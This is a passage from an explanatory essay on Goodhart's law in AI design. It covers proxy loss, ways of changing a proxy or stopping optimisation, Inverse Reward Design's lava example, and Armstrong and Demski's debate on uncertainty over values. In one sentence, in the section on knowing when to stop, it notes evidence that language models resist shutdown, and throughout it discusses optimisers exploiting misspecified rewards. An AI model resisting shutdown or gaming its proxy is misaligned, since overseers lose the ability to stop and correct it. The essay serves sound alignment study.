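People can still improve a proxy without knowing the final target. When doctors stopped judging heart drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats and counted deaths instead, they only needed to know that the new measure was clearly closer to what patients want. But recursive Goodhart's law weakens the hope that repairs will eventually turn the proxy into the target, because nobody could check that they had. If each repair is smaller than the last, the proxy may be close to the target, or its designers may have run out of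 ideas.

### Is it worth paying for the true target?

Neth presents the choice between definitions and proxies as a dilemma. A *broad* value function covers everything that matters, but people usually can't write one down. A *narrow* one, such as a function of money alone, is easy to write down, but maximising it eventually does harm if the conditions about omitted qualities described earlier hold.

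A possible way out is to pay what it costs to find the true function. Neth compares this cost, c, with the loss from using the proxy. If u is true value, the loss is:

ideal proxy loss = (highest possible u) − (u where the proxy is highest)

Finding and maximising the true function is better than maximising the proxy if c is less than this loss. In the earlier example with two features, value is x + y and 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20. The best outcome is worth about 6.64, while maximising x alone gives about 4.25, so the loss is about 2.39. If finding the true function takes c = 2 from the best outcome, about 4.64 remains, which is still more than 4.25.

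Leaving the world as it is may be better than either maximising the proxy or finding the true function. Neth therefore also defines *actual proxy loss* as the value of the present state minus the value of the state where the proxy is highest. If both features start at 3, the present state is worth 6 and the actual proxy loss is 1.75. Maximising the proxy would do harm, but so would giving up 2 in value to find the true function.

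This comparison is more useful for thinking about the problem than for making a decision. To calculate the ideal loss, someone has to know how much the best outcome is worth. That is hard before finding the true function, though a rough estimate might be possible. A platform with billions of users can justify spending far more to learn what those users value than a small website can.

### Changing the proxy and knowing when to stop

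Designers could keep replacing the proxy before it does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out an ideal version of this. At each moment, the proxy tracks only the feature that adds most to true value per extra unit of resources and the feature that adds least. The optimiser moves resources from the second to the first and leaves everything else alone.

Suppose value is x + y + z, and 2^x + 2^y + 2^z can be at most 20. The features x, y and z start at 3, 3 and 2, so they use 8, 8 and 4 units of resources. Moving resources from x to z until each uses 6 raises the total value from 8 to about 8.17. If the optimiser then keeps moving resources from the feature that uses the most to the one that uses the least, the total value approaches its maximum of about 8.21.

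Neth objects that the designers would need to know how much each feature contributes to true value and be able to measure every feature. If they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. They would also have to hold the other features constant. Requiring good results on several proxies at once avoids some of these demands but doesn't protect a quality that none of the proxies measures.

Neth still thinks it often makes sense to change a proxy. When an AI passes a test of intelligence without being generally intelligent, people who propose a harder test are sometimes accused of moving the goalposts. Neth defends them, arguing that the test was only ever a proxy and that they learned something from its failure.

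A less demanding remedy is to use the best proxy available and stop when true value starts to fall. The designers then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. This limits the damage, but it may not lead to the best outcome, and if value falls from the start, they will do some harm before they stop. Researchers who trained models on rubrics could tell roughly when to stop by using a stronger judge.

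Neth points out that harm may take time to appear and may have other causes. If a platform's new ranking starts to annoy people in March but they don't begin to leave until September, the platform will have optimised in the wrong direction for six months. When people leave, the reason may be a rival app rather than the ranking. Keeping some users on the old ranking helps to separate these causes, though it doesn't make slow effects appear sooner. Stopping an AI system also requires that it let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist shutdown, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

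### Treating the proxy as evidence

Designers could also build a system that treats its proxy as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who rewards her robot for reaching its destination quickly and staying off the grass. She tests it on a map of grass and dirt and doesn't think to mention lava. If the robot takes her reward literally, it may later drive into lava because the reward includes no penalty for doing so.

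Their robot instead considers which true rewards could have led Alice to write this one. It assumes that she chose a proxy that works well on the map she had in mind:

P(proxy, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward from following the proxy on that map)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and a higher β means that Alice is better at choosing proxies. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible true reward is. On a map without lava, Alice's proxy would serve a reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it equally well. Her choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

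What the robot does next depends on how it handles that uncertainty. Suppose a shortcut through lava is worth 2 if Alice doesn't mind lava and −100 if she does, and going round is worth 0:

| Probability that Alice minds lava | Average value of the shortcut | Choice by average value | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −49 | Go round | Go round |
| 1% | 0.98 | Shortcut | Go round |
| 0% | 2 | Shortcut | Shortcut |

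Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the worst case because a robot that maximises average value acts as if the average were a known reward. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other cautious methods, such as comparing each state with a familiar baseline. But no amount of caution helps in the last row, where the robot assigns zero probability to Alice minding lava.

In simulations where lava covered 5% of the new map, the cautious robot drove into lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed during design, but lava later produced the same reading as the destination on one and as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to the real destination, where both sensors agreed. It also did better than the literal robot when it had no lava detector and only 50 raw measurements of each square. The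 task was harder when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or destination, because the classifier could label lava as the destination.

The drawback of caution is that the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think asking the designer further questions will be essential. The method also assumes that the designer's errors aren't systematic and that the robot's list of possible rewards includes a good approximation of the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the central assumption that the proxy leads to roughly the right behaviour in the setting it was designed for.

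That assumption fits PageRank fairly well, because links were decent evidence of quality on the early web. A search engine designed with this in mind might flag a thousand new pages that all link to one site as unlike anything on the early web, and treat the resulting score as unreliable. But it might do the same to an honest site that suddenly became popular. Spammers, unlike the lava, can also make their links look like the ones the measure was designed for.

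### Uncertainty about what people value

Stuart Armstrong applied a similar idea to omitted qualities. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (Armstrong, 2018), an AI knows five qualities that people care about. It also has a list of 1,000 others and knows that people care about 100 of them, but not which. It has 1,000 units of resources, and each quality rises with the square root of the amount spent on it. Three possible goals lead to very different results:

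| What the AI maximises | Each known quality | Each quality on the list | Total for the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five known qualities | 14.1 | 0 | 70.7 | 0 |
| The expected total | 8.2 | 0.82 | 122.5 | 0.82 |
| The expected minimum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 104.7 | 1.0 |

An AI that knows only that its list of qualities leaves something out will spend two-thirds of its resources on the list. Maximising the total is best if people can accept less of one quality in exchange for more of another, but maximising the minimum is better if losing any one quality would ruin the others.

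If people also care about a quality that isn't on the list, all three versions of the AI devote nothing to it. More evidence wouldn't help, because the AI gives that possibility a starting probability of zero, and Bayes' rule only multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the evidence. Armstrong acknowledged that the list has to come from somewhere, writing in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* that an AI whose goal refers only to world GDP and human survival will never care about happiness, however its designers combine the two.

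Demski doubted that uncertainty would be enough even if the true function were on the list. A weighted average of many slightly wrong functions is also slightly wrong, and a powerful optimiser can exploit it, so an AI that maximises the average is still using an enriched proxy. Suppose the true function has a probability of 40% and the wrong ones total 60%. If one plan scores 1 on every wrong function and 0 on the true one, and a rival plan scores the reverse, the AI will choose the first plan because its average score is 0.6 rather than 0.4. Without further assumptions, the true function is sure to have some influence only if its probability is above one half.

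Armstrong replied that this changes if losing something important is very bad. If the first plan scored −10 on the true function, its average would be −3.4 and the AI would reject it. Demski agreed that such assumptions help, but doubted that people have an exact utility function that the list could contain.

Armstrong and his readers also disagreed about when to plan for the worst case. Armstrong generally prefers an average that includes everything designers know about the possible harms, because an AI that looks only at the worst case may give up a great deal to prevent a trivial or very unlikely harm. One reader answered with the example of driving across a minefield. If the mines are scattered at random, the driver should take the route with the lowest average risk. But if an enemy can predict the driver's choice, the enemy will mine that route, so the driver should choose partly at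 random to limit the harm from the worst arrangement of mines. Search engines also face opponents who can predict their choices and exploit them.
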